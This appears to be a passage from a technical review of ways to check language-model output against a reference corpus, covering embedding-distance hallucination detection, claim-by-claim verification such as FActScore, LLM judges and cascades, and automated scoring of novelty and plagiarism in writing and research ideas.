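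### A difference with another explanation

In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) report that hallucinated and correct answers differ in embedding space. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 about events between September 2022 and September 2023, using 64 questions. They labelled all of Llama 2's answers as hallucinations because its training data ended before that period, and all of Llama 3's as correct because its training data covered it.

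They reduced each answer to one to ten keywords, embedded these and measured the distance between every two answers from the same model. With 16 answers per question, each model had 1,024 answers and 523,776 distances. The difference between the distributions of distances for Llama 2 and Llama 3 was statistically significant for every number of keywords and answers they tested.

However, every hallucination came from one model and every correct answer from the other. Two models can differ in vocabulary, style and length even when both are right, so the distances may reflect which model wrote an answer rather than whether it is true. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may also have been wrong. The significance tests add little evidence, because with half a million distances even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

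They classified a new answer by comparing its distances from the earlier answers with the two distributions. The best of about 210 combinations of settings was correct 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another combination they report was correct only 47% of the time. A fairer experiment would compare right and wrong answers by the same model to the same questions.

### Errors that distance can and cannot catch

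Marín's study gives a better idea of which errors change an embedding enough to be detected. One of his measures subtracts the question's embedding from the answer's and compares the direction of the result with the average direction for verified question-and-answer pairs. If an answer brings in foreign material, such as an institution that doesn't exist, the direction should differ from that average.

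Marín tested this on 900 claims that specialists in 32 fields had labelled. The direction score had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for an entailment model. On sentences from WikiBio, the entailment model did better by 0.13. Marín says this is because WikiBio's labels combine invented content with small factual errors, and his score can detect only the invented content. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result. The entailment model also received only the question and the answer, without a source document, so these tests are weak evidence of how well entailment works when there is a passage to check against.

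Marín used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to test errors that keep the wording of a correct answer. Each question has one true answer and one that repeats a common misconception. The direction score had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Plain cosine similarity scored 0.37, so the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.73, but Marín attributes this to style, because TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more cautious.

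Marín defines such errors as false answers whose embeddings fall among those of plausible answers, so almost by definition, distance can't detect them. The answers his volunteer wrote from memory give some indication of which false answers end up there. Where the subject required an explanation of how something works, the correct answer was closer to the question in 88% of pairs. For technical subjects with a fixed pattern of description, such as programming, it was closer in only 57%.

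Two examples illustrate the difference. For a question about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the false answer described correcting the way proteins fold, which brought in words from another part of biology. For a question about GROUP BY, a database command that collects rows with the same value, the false answer described splitting a query across several computers. It still described what a database command does and when to use it, so its embedding stayed close to that of the correct answer.

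Measuring distance can therefore catch answers on the wrong subject, such as those that Sinha swapped between questions, and some invented content that uses unfamiliar vocabulary. It is likely to miss a wrong number, a missing "not" or a wrong relation between the right names. Wrong relations also accounted for most of the errors that QuCo-RAG's entity counts missed. Nobody has measured how common each of these errors is in the output of current models, so the overall share that a distance threshold would catch is unknown.

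This weakness matters a great deal for legal and financial text. Marín's volunteer also answered a question about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, and invented compulsory payouts at age 65 and a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. All the terms in the answer belong to the subject, and a corpus of financial regulations would contain many similar sentences. A small distance should therefore not count as confirmation that a rate, deadline or exemption is correct.

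## Checking claims one at a time against retrieved passages

A program can use embedding distance only to find relevant passages, not to judge support, and then have a language model or a smaller classifier compare those passages with the output. Either can check details, such as whether the passage and the output give the same year.

### One sentence, three claims

Suppose a model's biography of Jane Austen includes the sentence "She wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, completed the manuscript in 1797 and published it in 1811." The corpus is an encyclopedia whose entry on the novel lists Austen as the author and 1813 as the publication year, but doesn't mention the manuscript.

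The program first splits the sentence into single claims. "She published it in 1811" would make a poor search query, so the program replaces "she" and "it" with the names they stand for. It then retrieves the passages nearest to each claim and gives them to the checker along with the claim.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the entry contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. | Austen is the author | Supported |
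| Jane Austen completed the manuscript of *Pride and Prejudice* in 1797. | Nothing about the manuscript | Not found |
| Jane Austen published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1811. | Publication in 1813 | Contradicted |

Finally, the program combines the verdicts. It can report the fraction of claims that are supported, such as one in three, or reject the whole sentence if any claim failed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the general form of this procedure, which is usually called decompose-then-verify.

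Many checkers use only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", which puts the 1797 date in the same class as the wrong year of publication. An entailment classifier can keep them apart. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives each claim the score

score = highest probability that a passage entails the claim − highest probability that a passage contradicts it

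With invented probabilities, the 1811 claim might score 0.02 − 0.95 = −0.93, and the 1797 claim 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. A score near zero usually means no passage clearly supports or contradicts the claim. It can also mean that one passage supports the claim and another contradicts it, so a user whose corpus contains contradictions should look at both probabilities.

### FActScore and its successors

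The best-known version of the procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single label per sentence would have lost a lot of information. The score for one biography y is

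f(y) = number of claims in y that the corpus supports / number of claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The Austen sentence would score 1/3. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the corpus does not contradict itself.

Freelancers checked the claims against English Wikipedia for about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

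Min and colleagues then automated the check and reported an error of less than 2%. That figure is the gap between the human and automated scores for a whole system, using the automated variant that came closest for that system. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a whole-system score. Labelling every claim at random would come within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's true score and 8.3 of ChatGPT's, because both true scores are near 50%. The automated FActScore is therefore better evidence about a system's average accuracy than about any particular claim.

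The score also doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so a model could improve its score by writing less. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

SAFE (2024) follows the same steps but looks for evidence with a web search. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained a model to extract and verify claims in one pass, and the model's results were close to those of a slower method that does the two steps separately. GPT-4o, given three examples of the combined task, found no verifiable claim in about 29% of the test cases.

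In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked claims from six research agents, systems that search the web and write reports. If the documents cited for a claim didn't support it, their program searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They classified the claim as citing the wrong source if the program found support there, and as made up if it didn't. On 100 tasks chosen because they provoke errors, the agents made up 10% to 15% of their claims and cited the wrong source for another 7% to 21%. These figures may be underestimates, because the judge had instructions to accept ambiguous claims.

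### Errors in splitting

Current language models rarely distort a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

It is less clear whether splitting makes the final verdicts more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree and proposes that splitting helps only if the program finds evidence for each part and judges each part reliably.

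Checking claims one at a time can lead a checker to reject sentences that are fully supported. If it accepts 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a sentence with four supported claims passes in full only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. But a single wrong detail is easier to catch when the checker reads it on its own.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, found both effects when they tested their system on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. The system splits a claim into parts, has several models check each part, and accepts the claim only if its parts hold. On summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its models caught 21 when checking each summary as a whole. Catching the extra unsupported summaries often depended on checking one sentence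 at a time.

The system accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the same single model. The system tended to reject fair paraphrases or object to trivial missing details. It differs from the single model in more than splitting, so splitting may not explain the whole change. Hobbs and Hinson also sell the system, and they relied on AI agents to read the samples of errors.

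### Evidence that is missed or missing

The checker can judge a claim only against the passages it receives. Zhan and colleagues varied the minimum similarity a passage needed to reach their checker, using FEVER, a large set of claims to verify against Wikipedia. The checker did best with a minimum of 0.4, when 95.2% of its verdicts were correct. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at 0.3 and by about 15 points at 0.7.

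A strict cutoff discards passages that the checker needs, while a loose one does little harm here because a checker that reads the passages can ignore irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest with passages of 15 sentences, and passages of fewer than five often left out necessary context.

People also miss evidence. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three of the labels were wrong, typically because the information was not in the Wikipedia article about the person. For example, Wikipedia mentions Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* only in the article about the newspaper.

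Another seven claims, including one that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, got the label because they were missing from Wikipedia and probably would have been there if they were true. That inference is reasonable for a film role, since both the actress and the film have articles. It is weaker for another of the seven, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charity, but a two-label checker treats both claims the same way.

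### Judges that answer from memory

The facts an LLM judge learned in training can override the retrieved passage. Without passages, ChatGPT judged 82% of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT to be true, while human annotators found support for only 42.5%. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT's figure fell to 47.6%, much closer to the annotators' figure, though a judge may still not rely on the passages fully.

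One way to test whether a judge relies on the retrieved evidence is to remove it. If the judge does rely on it, its verdict should change to "not enough information". In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept its original verdict on FEVER claims after the evidence was removed. The model is small and dates from 2024, and larger ones may behave differently.

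*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers that judges were told to grade against. The judges became less accurate when the new reference conflicted with their own knowledge, but not when it agreed. They could therefore follow the instructions, and the conflict caused the errors.

In a corpus check, these errors could lead a judge to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. A judge that learned the 1797 date may mark the claim as supported even though the encyclopedia doesn't contain it. If a federal regulation changed in 2020, a judge that learned the new rule may reject a claim that correctly describes the 2016 edition. A user can test for this by removing the passages from some test cases, or changing a date in the passages, and checking whether the verdicts change.

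### Accuracy and cost of different checkers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. MiniCheck and similar checkers are also small, but their developers train them on artificial examples specifically to check claims against documents. *Verify with Caution* (2025) notes that some of these checkers can't read a long document at once, so the program has to divide it. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text.

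Systems tested on LLM-AggreFact are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing scores 50%. In *HalluGuard* (2025), the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B scored 77.6%. By November 2026 the best published score was 79.5%, from a decision model with 27 billion parameters. Hobbs and Hinson's combined system matched that score. Progress has been slow, and the leading systems still score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the benchmark's 11 datasets.

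Systems with similar balanced accuracy can differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
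| GauntletScore, which combines all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The combined system's lead over the frontier model is too small to be statistically significant. The decision models miss about a third of unsupported claims, while the frontier model misses about a fifth but wrongly rejects twice as many supported claims.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found a similar pattern on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for the decision model Jev and 73.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14%. Checking 1,000 claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification, but they published all their predictions. They told Astra to return only a label, and it did little reasoning, so the test may understate what it can do.

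LLM judges make far fewer errors than distance thresholds do, although they are opaque, expensive and sometimes wrong. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of supported answers, but it detected only two-thirds of the hallucinations. Embedding distances are opaque too, and a judge's verdict at least comes with a passage that a person can read.

The accuracy of these checks depends on the judge, however. In *HalluScan* (2026), an LLM judge gave nearly every answer the same score and had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance, while an entailment classifier reached 0.58. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected one large model as a judge because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. A user should therefore test a judge on labelled examples from the intended corpus.

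Web searches may cost more than the judge. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated that fact-checking an article with an AI agent cost about 18 cents, roughly two-thirds of it for web searches. Generating the article with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents. Searching a fixed local corpus avoids the web search fees.

### Counting new claims

The same procedure can measure novelty if the program counts the claims that the corpus doesn't contain. *NovAScore* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024) splits a document into short units of information and compares each one with units from earlier documents. It retrieves up to five earlier units with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, and GPT-4o decides whether these entail the unit being checked. If they don't, the unit counts as new. A unit that contradicts the earlier ones also counts as new, so a false claim such as "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*"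 would raise a document's score.

Some new information is trivial, so NovAScore gives less weight to units that don't appear in a summary of the document:

NovAScore = sum of the weights of the new units / total number of units

Units in the summary have weight 1. If they make up a share p of all units, the others have weight

w = min(1, α(p − β)³ + γ)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, a document with two of its ten units in the summary has w = (0.2 − 0.5)³ + 0.7 = 0.673. If one of those two units and three of the other eight are new, the score is (1 + 3 × 0.673) / 10 = 0.30, compared with 0.40 without the weights.

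Ai and colleagues compared the scores with human labels for 500 documents from each of two news collections. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.48. When they replaced the entailment step with a cosine threshold, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.45. They chose the weights separately for each collection, and no weighting worked best for the first.

They also had two people label the individual units in 32 news articles. GPT-4o's entailment verdicts matched these labels 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the cosine threshold. Document scores based on GPT-4o's verdicts and those based on the human labels had a correlation of 0.92 without weights and 0.84 with them. These correlations are high, but both scores used the same list of units, which GPT-4o had extracted. The annotators found no false units in that list, but nobody measured how much information it left out.

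The better results required 1.5 to 1.7 million tokens to split and summarise 500 documents, and another 0.8 to 0.9 million for the entailment step. The cosine threshold needed no calls to GPT-4o.

### Using a cheap check first

A cascade is meant to save money by sending only difficult cases to an expensive LLM judge. Zhan and colleagues first run an entailment classifier and accept its verdict if its confidence is above 0.99; otherwise, they use the LLM's verdict.

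| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Claims settled by the classifier | 261 (40%) | 111 (40%) |
| Classifier's accuracy on those claims | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of the LLM alone, all claims | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of the cascade, all claims | 94.0% | 86.2% |

The cascade made 40% fewer LLM calls with no loss of accuracy. The classifier's training data included FEVER, so the results on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, are a better guide to how it would do on a new corpus.

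Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade in which Jev answers first and Astra takes over when Jev's confidence is low. They chose the confidence threshold on one part of the data and scored the cascade on the rest. The cascade sent 30% of the claims to Astra and cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims. Its balanced accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as Astra alone, but it let through 19% of unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14%. When they chose the threshold on the same claims they scored, balanced accuracy rose to 75.8%, which shows that tuning and scoring on the same data can easily make a cascade look better than it is.

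Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random scored 73.4% and cost $2.81. The difference from the real cascade is too small to confirm with 495 claims, so the savings may come simply from using Astra less often. Jev's confidence only moderately predicted its errors. A router that sent Astra exactly the claims Jev gets wrong would reach 82.9% balanced accuracy.

Other cascades use different first steps. HaluGate, part of the *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), first skips requests that need no fact-checking, such as creative writing, which make up 40% to 60% of queries in practice. It then marks suspicious words in the remaining answers and uses an entailment classifier to label them as contradicted or unsupported. *MAM-AI* ran a detector that flags too much and had GPT-5 re-examine only the flagged answers. At best 57% of the detector's flags were correct, so the second step removed many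 false alarms, but it could not catch hallucinations the detector had missed.

None of these cascades starts with an embedding distance, and that design appears to be untested. The program could label a claim "not found" if every passage is far from it, and send the rest to a judge. It could not safely approve the closest claims, because a wrong number or a missing "not" barely changes the distance. If 200 of 1,000 claims were far from every passage, the judge would read the other 800, and the cost at Astra's price would fall only from $8.93 to $7.14. A fair test would measure how many unsupported claims get through and compare the design with sending the same number of randomly chosen claims to the judge.

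## Telling a new idea from an unsupported one

If a language model writes a sentence that lies far from everything in the corpus, that is a reason for concern in an answer about federal regulations but may be welcome in the plot of a novel. Davydov and colleagues suggest using their novelty score to train models, rewarding high novelty in creative tasks and low novelty where answers must follow a source.

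Nonsense is also far from the corpus. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar give the example of "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram", which does not occur in Dolma and so counts as a new four-word phrase. To tell a good idea from a mistake, the user also needs a judgement of correctness or quality that does not depend on distance from the corpus.

If the corpus contains the sentence "Grantees shall report every quarter", the two judgements can combine in four ways.

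| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the corpus | "Grantees must report every three months" | "A grantee need not file a quarterly report" |
| Far from the corpus | A real duty that the corpus omits | An invented duty, or nonsense |

Fiction has no correct answer, so there the second judgement is whether the sentence makes sense and works in the story.

### An answer about chewing gum

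Davydov and colleagues used the TruthfulQA question "What happens if you swallow gum?", for which the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. The larger SmolLM2 base model's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, got a calibrated similarity score of 4.88 (lower scores mean more novelty). The instruction-tuned version's answer, that gum can block the digestive system and it is best to avoid swallowing it, scored 0.51, so it looks much more novel. The automatic test counted both answers as correct.

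Davydov and colleagues describe the second answer as offering more detail and advice, possibly because of instruction tuning. It looks more like an error of emphasis. Swallowed gum has caused blockages, but only rarely and mostly in people who swallowed a lot of it, so the warning is literally true but gives a false impression of the risk. The idea is also hardly new, since parents have long told children something similar.

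The researchers' filter for correct answers let this warning through, so it may let other misleading answers through too. Some of the novelty they attribute to instruction tuning could therefore be error, though a single example can't show how much. For open-ended writing, which has no answer key, they read a sample and removed the incoherent texts. The scores did not change significantly, but this check does not address fluent false statements.

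### What professional writers call creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty identifies creative writing. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and had two models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 25 passages each from summaries of the human ones. They recruited 26 professional writers and had three of them read each passage and judge highlighted phrases from it. A phrase counted as creative if the writer found that it made sense on its own, fit its context and was original.

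To measure n-gram novelty, the researchers used the ∞-gram model: the less probable a phrase's words were, given the corpus, the more novel the phrase. They then fitted a statistical model of the form

log-odds that a phrase is creative = constant + β × novelty + adjustments

The adjustments account for the source of the text (a person or one of the models), for writers who called phrases creative more readily than others, and for passages whose subject led to more creative phrases. An increase of one standard deviation in a phrase's novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer called it creative.

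N-gram novelty is therefore related to creativity, but it is a poor way to find creative phrases. Writers judged only about 9% of the phrases in the top quarter for novelty to be creative. This rate is low partly because creative phrases were rare, and writers found only 7% of all highlighted phrases original. The top quarter did somewhat better than average, but a program that selected its phrases would still be wrong about ten times for each success. It would also miss creative phrases made of ordinary words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". About a quarter of the creative phrases had below-average n-gram novelty.

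Among phrases in the models' text that made sense on their own, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds that a phrase fit its context by 16% for OLMo and 38% for the larger and newer OLMo-2. Human writing showed no such effect. A high novelty score is therefore more suspect when a model wrote the text.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that a writer called a phrase in these passages creative were about half those for human text. One phrase that didn't fit was GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". More novel phrases again seemed to fit less well, but the effect was not statistically significant in this small sample.

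The researchers then asked language models to find the phrases that the writers had marked. For original phrases, the best models had F1 scores above 40 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random selection. For phrases that did not fit their context, all models scored below 20, compared with about 2 for random selection. The models were therefore worse at finding phrases that did not fit, which is the judgement most needed alongside a novelty score.

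### Combining novelty with quality

One way to use both judgements is to put them into a single score. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, take the harmonic mean of originality, which is n-gram novelty relative to the model's training data, and quality, which GPT-4o rates:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality and quality are each scored from 0 to 1. Nonsense with originality 1 and quality 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. A perfect poem copied from the training data would also have a harmonic mean of 0, because its originality is 0.

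The instruction-tuned OLMo model, for example, wrote lines of poetry with an average originality of 0.705 for runs of five tokens and an average quality of 0.617. The harmonic mean of these averages is

2 × 0.705 × 0.617 / (0.705 + 0.617) ≈ 0.66

Padmakumar and colleagues report 0.59 because they calculate the harmonic mean for each line before averaging. This gives a lower result than taking the harmonic mean of the averages when some lines are original but bad and others are good but copied. For example, if one line scores 1 for originality and 0.2 for quality, and another scores 0.2 and 1, each has a harmonic mean of 0.33, although average originality and average quality are both 0.6.

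The combined score can reverse a conclusion drawn from originality alone. OLMo's base model wrote poetry with more unseen five-token runs than the human reference lines (0.41 against 0.36), but the poetry's quality was much lower (0.39 against 0.63). Across three n-gram lengths, the model's combined score averaged 30% below the human lines' score. Raising the model's temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, kept increasing originality, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as quality dropped sharply.

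This method depends on the quality rating. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, so they are a rough guide. The instructions for rating stories reward coherence, grammar and relevance to the prompt, and a fluent fabrication could have all three.

For factual answers, quality would have to mean correctness, but the harmonic mean of originality and quality would still be the wrong formula. An exact quotation of the right regulation may be the best possible answer, yet it would score 0 because its originality is 0. A legal assistant's answers need to be checked for correctness, with distance from the reference corpus used only as a warning.

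### Research proposals with hidden sources

AI-generated research proposals are hard to judge for originality because an idea may come from a paper the reader has never seen. In an earlier study, experts rated proposals from a language model as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to assume that each proposal was plagiarised and to look for its source.

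The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 36 of them as new proposals, using the earlier study's program. The other 14 were examples that the developers of two AI research systems had published to showcase their systems. An expert scored a document 5 if its method matched existing work point by point, and 4 if much of it came from two or three earlier papers. The researchers then asked those papers' authors to confirm the match.

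The authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). The experts gave six more documents such scores, but the authors did not reply. Including these would raise the share to 36%. The experts were told to assume plagiarism, so they may have found too much of it, and some authors did lower the scores. But the experts may also have missed sources, since a thorough search takes a long time.

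The program that wrote the new proposals checked each one for plagiarism by searching for similar papers and having the model compare them with the proposal. This check normally discards about 1% of proposals. The authors confirmed plagiarism in seven (19%) of the 36 new proposals that passed it.

To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and ran several detectors on them.

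| Method | Plagiarised proposals detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for papers | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for papers | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, which searches by embedding and keyword | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service | 0% |

The last two rows come from only 36 proposals. All the test proposals were plagiarised, so the table shows recall but not false alarms. Even so, the difference between the first two rows and the next two shows that the main difficulty was finding the source rather than recognising the match.

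### Distance, copying and originality

An old idea can be far from everything in the corpus even if the corpus contains its source, so a large distance is weak evidence of originality. One of the plagiarised proposals described a "resonance graph" where the original paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched step by step. A search for the new term would not find the old one, and an embedding search may fail too if enough of the vocabulary has changed. This can also happen when two fields have different names for the same idea.

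A small distance does not prove copying either, because correct solutions to the same mathematics problem resemble each other anyway. Davydov and colleagues warn against using their scores to identify memorised text or to support claims about copyright.

A real contribution can also be very similar to existing work. If many papers claim that a drug helps with a disease, the hypothesis that it has no effect might be important, but it differs from their claim by little more than a "not", so a distance score would probably make it look unoriginal.

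### How scientists rate AI ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared automatic scores with the opinions of 6,749 scientists. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of each scientist's recent paper, but not the scientist's own hypothesis, and asked for new hypotheses. The scientists rated the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, among other things.

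The more an AI hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the less novel and the more probable the scientist thought it was. In a corpus check, distance from the reference text can likewise suggest either that a claim is new or that it is unsupported. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas they considered probable than ideas they considered novel. Their ratings are informed opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

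The researchers then took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses and checked whether automatic methods could pick the one the scientist had rated more novel. N-gram novelty, semantic distance, an entailment score and LLM judges all performed close to chance. The link between resemblance and perceived novelty can still hold, because a tendency across thousands of ratings can be too weak to decide individual pairs.

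A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing correctly in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, they found that two reviewers of the same two conference papers agreed on which was better in about 61% of cases. The task was different, but the result suggests that experts disagree too often for any automatic method to match every expert's opinion.

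### Testing automated judges of novelty

Many AI research systems now use a language model to decide which of their ideas are new. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test of this ability from 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated for novelty. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), which used this test, the best model had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the five possible ratings) of 17.1 out of 100, while choosing ratings at random would score up to 20. The models mostly rated ideas 3 or 4 and rarely identified the most or least novel ones.

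Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, set an easier task with more extreme cases. Their novel ideas came from highly rated papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had praised their originality. The less novel ones came from poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted for an idea without any other help. Nobody had rated most of the generated ideas, but a computer science professor compared 30 of them with human ideas, without knowing which were which, and preferred the human idea every time.

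The best of six judges, Claude Opus 4.6, had a macro-F1 of about 80 when it classified human ideas one at a time. But small changes to the instructions had large effects. When GPT-5.4 chose between a human idea and a generated one, removing a sentence about what reviewers had found lowered its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so these changes show errors whether or not the labels are correct.

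Showing the judges related papers helped some of them and made others worse. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of existing parts. Another correctly called an idea unoriginal, then reversed its verdict because the retrieved papers included nothing similar. A user of embedding distance can make the same two mistakes by treating familiar parts as proof of copying or an incomplete search as proof of originality.

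More elaborate systems did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 macro-F1 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two programs built to check novelty, and a cheap prompt to an ordinary language model beat both by 8 to 29 points.

LLM judges may also prefer ideas that language models wrote. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared generated research questions with questions reconstructed from published papers. LLM judges favoured the generated questions, while experts favoured those from the papers and found many of the generated ones too narrow. Part of the judges' preference may come from the scoring, which compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from a paper.

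### New to the corpus but common among models

A model can give the same idea to everyone who asks, even if that idea is absent from the corpus. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were only about three-quarters as spread out in embedding space as the titles of human papers on the same topics. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step produced especially similar hypotheses, while those from reasoning models varied more. Someone looking for an original idea should therefore ask several models the same question many times and add the answers to the reference corpus. An idea that recurs in those answers is unlikely to be unusual, even if it is far from anything in the published literature.
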